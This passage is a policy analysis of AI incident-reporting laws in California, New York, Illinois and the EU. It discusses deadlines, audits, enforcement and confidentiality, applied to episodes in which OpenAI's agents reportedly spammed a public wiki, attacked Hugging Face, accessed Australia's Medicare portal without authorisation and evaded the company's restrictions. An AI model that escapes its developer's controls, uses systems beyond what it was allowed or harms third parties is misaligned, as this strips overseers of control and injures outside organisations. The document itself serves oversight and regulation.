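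The case for reporting was stronger once similarly coordinated agents had attacked Hugging Face, because SB 53 lists a cyberattack without human oversight among the ways a catastrophe could happen. A cautious lawyer might have advised a report then, but the law's damage threshold is so high that it probably didn't require one. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events".

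The European categories fit only slightly better. Anyone may edit DseWiki, so the agents didn't have to break in, and having to delete thousands of junk posts is more a nuisance than serious harm to property. A regulator could argue that the agents breached OpenAI's own security by getting around its restrictions, in which case the five-day limit would apply.

OpenAI reported the episode to the European Commission anyway, by 7 September, though the Commission would not give the exact date. The filing doesn't show that OpenAI thought it had a legal duty to report, because a company can report out of caution and, according to the code's preamble, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

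Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who campaigns on AI regulation, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. It may have, depending on when the European Commission received the company's report. If the report arrived before OpenAI's 31 August letter to Congress, the company had already told the EU about an event that it described to Congress only in a vague footnote, if at all.

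### The Medicare portal

Unless somebody was injured, SB 53 would again cover the agents' unauthorized access to Australia's Medicare scheme only under the deception category. That category requires that the agents deceived OpenAI to evade its controls, and that they did so in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

In Europe, the five-day category for a serious cybersecurity breach fits best, though whether this breach was serious depends on what the agents reached and what they did there. The two-day category would apply only if they had seriously and irreversibly disrupted the scheme, which merely viewing a portal would not do. Whether a European reporting duty covers a breach in Australia is also debatable, since the act mainly concerns risks to people and markets in the EU.

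Even a clear breach of these rules would not have entitled Australia to a warning, because none of the AI laws in the table requires a developer to notify the organisation its model has affected. A company could report promptly and fully to the authorities in Sacramento or Brussels without telling the victim. Other laws, such as those on personal data, do sometimes require that notice.

### When a company is "aware"

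The date OpenAI became aware of each event matters as much as the definition. For the wiki, the table below uses 21 June, when visitors from OpenAI's network first browsed the site, and 14 August, one possible reading of the "weeks" in Reuters' account. For Medicare, it uses the first and last days of August, the month when OpenAI learned of the access. The table assumes that each event was reportable. The 72-hour column shows what New York and Illinois would have required if their laws had been in force.

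| When OpenAI became aware | 72 hours (New York, Illinois) | 5 days (EU, serious cybersecurity breach) | 15 days (California; EU, other serious harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki, 21 June | 24 June | 26 June | 6 July |
| Wiki, 14 August | 17 August | 19 August | 29 August |
| Medicare, 1 August | 4 August | 6 August | 16 August |
| Medicare, 31 August | 3 September | 5 September | 15 September |

OpenAI notified the Australian government on 10 September. That would have been late under the five-day standard whichever day in August OpenAI learned of the access, and on time under the 15-day standard only if it learned on or after 26 August.

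In the wiki case, the Commission's confirmation is compatible with either a prompt report or a very late one. If the report arrived on 7 September itself, it would have met the 15-day limit only if OpenAI became aware on or after 23 August. If the 15 days ran from 21 June, the report would have been nine weeks overdue. The Commission could settle this by releasing the date of receipt, which would reveal nothing confidential about OpenAI's models.

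The laws also differ on what a company must know before the reporting period begins. California counts from "discovering the critical safety incident", which could mean discovering the event or discovering that the event qualifies. On the second reading, the period never begins if the company classifies the event as research. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final version of the RAISE Act, largely fixes this. Its 72-hour period can begin when the company decides that an incident has occurred, or when it learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test.

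That wording is better because a regulator can argue about what the transcripts showed without having to prove what anyone concluded from them. But it leaves open whose knowledge counts as the company's. The company may have learned the facts when an engineer opened the wiki, or only when a manager with authority over incidents heard about it. Regulators could say in guidance that an employee's knowledge counts once the employee has a duty to pass it on.

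Under the preamble to the European code, companies should keep records in advance, because information leading up to an incident may be lost or overwritten before anyone is aware of the incident. OpenAI's repairs in July, which wiped the agents' message board, show how easily this can happen.

Signatories must also watch outside sources such as media reports and incident databases, and give third parties a clear way to report incidents to them. Such a channel could have helped with the wiki. Roughly half of the agents' accounts there had names referring to OpenAI, so a moderator who knew about the channel might have written to the company in June.

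### Audits in Illinois

The reliability of a filing depends on the company that writes it, and Illinois will be the first state to require an outside check. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From January 2028, the law requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year.

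The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read this material on the premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls and describe the evidence the audit covered.

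DLA Piper (2026) notes that the audit covers the section on safety frameworks. That section also contains the rules on transparency reports, summaries of internal risk and misleading statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section, so an auditor doesn't directly check whether the company reported every incident it should have.

An auditor may still be able to check this indirectly. Each company must describe in its framework how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and must comply with that framework. If a company commits to escalating every serious alert within a day, the auditor can look for alerts that nobody escalated. But the company writes the framework, and a vague one would give the auditor much less to check.

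The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It sends the state only the redacted copy, and it may keep permitted redactions in place even when officials ask for the report. Another provision exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public-records requests, so the legislature apparently expected officials to obtain some. It should have given them a clear right to do so.

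The pool of qualified auditors may be small. Ordinary audit firms may not know enough about AI safety, and researchers who do may lack audit experience or sufficient independence, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether free computing of the kind METR accepted from OpenAI would disqualify an auditor.

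### Enforcement so far

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on these models, including by requesting information or access to a model, on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). If OpenAI was aware of the wiki by 21 June, its reporting deadlines passed before then. Its duty to report already applied, but the Commission would find it easier to act on a failure that continued into August or began later.

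By early September, 15 US states had demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the Hugging Face attack, The Next Web reported. California says OpenAI gave inadequate answers to its investigative subpoenas. On 16 November, it sued the company under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53.

The state had practical reasons to use these older laws. California is asking the court for an injunction and an order to abate the alleged nuisance, but SB 53 provides only for civil penalties. SB 53 also requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but gives it no power of its own to demand the records behind them.

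The complaint alleges more than 80 losses of control, very few of which are likely to meet the definition of a critical safety incident. If all of them did and OpenAI had failed to report any, the maximum penalty would be a little over $80 million, at $1 million each.

An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC has no incident-reporting rule for AI models, so it would have to rely mainly on its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices. That power could cover a company that told customers its models were under control when it knew they were not.

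Private citizens can't enforce the deadlines. New York's act rules out private lawsuits over violations, as the risk and insurance publisher IRMI explains, and so does Illinois's. In California, only the attorney general can seek penalties for a missed report.

### A national standard

The Trump administration has been promoting a single federal law in place of separate state rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. All three state laws already let a state agency designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then comply with the federal version.

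The states set different conditions for accepting a federal system. California's office can accept one that sends it nothing, while New York requires a copy of each report at the same time as the federal authorities receive it. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if that standard also requires independent audits comparable to the state's own.

The proposed FRONTIER Act would therefore have to match these terms to substitute for the state laws, unless Congress overrode those laws outright. Like the whistleblower bill, the Act will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

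The federal measures adopted in 2026 are voluntary. In June, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord in which they agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported.

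The accord could keep directors better informed, because an auditor with access to the company's records might find warnings that executives had left out of a briefing. But it would be a poor substitute for the state rules, because nobody can take a signatory to court for breaking it and none of those three commitments requires signatories to tell the government about an incident by a certain date.

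### Do short deadlines produce bad reports?

A company that must report an incident within 72 hours may still know very little about it. The full scale of the Hugging Face attack took more than a month to emerge, so a report written in the first three days would have missed most of it. Companies might also send regulators many trivial or mistaken reports to avoid a fine, and the staff writing them would have less time to contain the incident.

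But the first report needs only three or four facts and a short description, which take an hour or two to write. An early warning lets officials ask questions while the company still has its logs. The European code sensibly leaves the rest for later, requiring updates every four weeks until the company resolves the incident and a final report within 60 days after that.

The American laws are weaker here. In all three states, a developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one, but does not have to. A company could report "an agent accessed an outside system" on the third day, discover on the thirtieth that hundreds had, and leave its report unchanged. The rules against materially misleading statements might cover a serious case, but a duty to update would be simpler to enforce.

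OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald, which suggests that they can accept a 72-hour deadline. The bill defines an incident so narrowly that they will seldom have to meet that deadline, which may also have influenced their support. If legislators widen the definition to cover events like the wiki posts, companies could reasonably ask for more time to report the less urgent ones.

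### Do confidential reports help the public?

All the AI incident reports in the table are confidential. California's legislature found that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a description of a flaw that can still be exploited. Companies may also be more candid with officials than with the press.

But officials need the time and expertise to understand what they receive. The experts who led the drafting of the European code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned in 2025 that nobody there had the job of tracking developments at the frontier. In California, the legislature and governor may see only part of an incident report, because the office that passes it to them may redact information that companies call trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025).

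California's first public report of anonymised incident totals is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If it lists no incidents, readers won't know whether nothing serious happened, companies decided that their incidents fell outside the definition, or companies failed to report them. A higher total would also be hard to interpret without knowing how long each company took to report.

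The states could publish more without exposing anyone's secrets. For each incident, they could give its category, when it happened, when the company discovered it, when the state learned of it, and whether the company had told those affected. They would need to start asking companies when they discovered the incident and whether they told those affected, since the required fields don't include either. A company might still be identifiable because so few developers are large enough to be covered, but that is a weak reason to withhold the dates.
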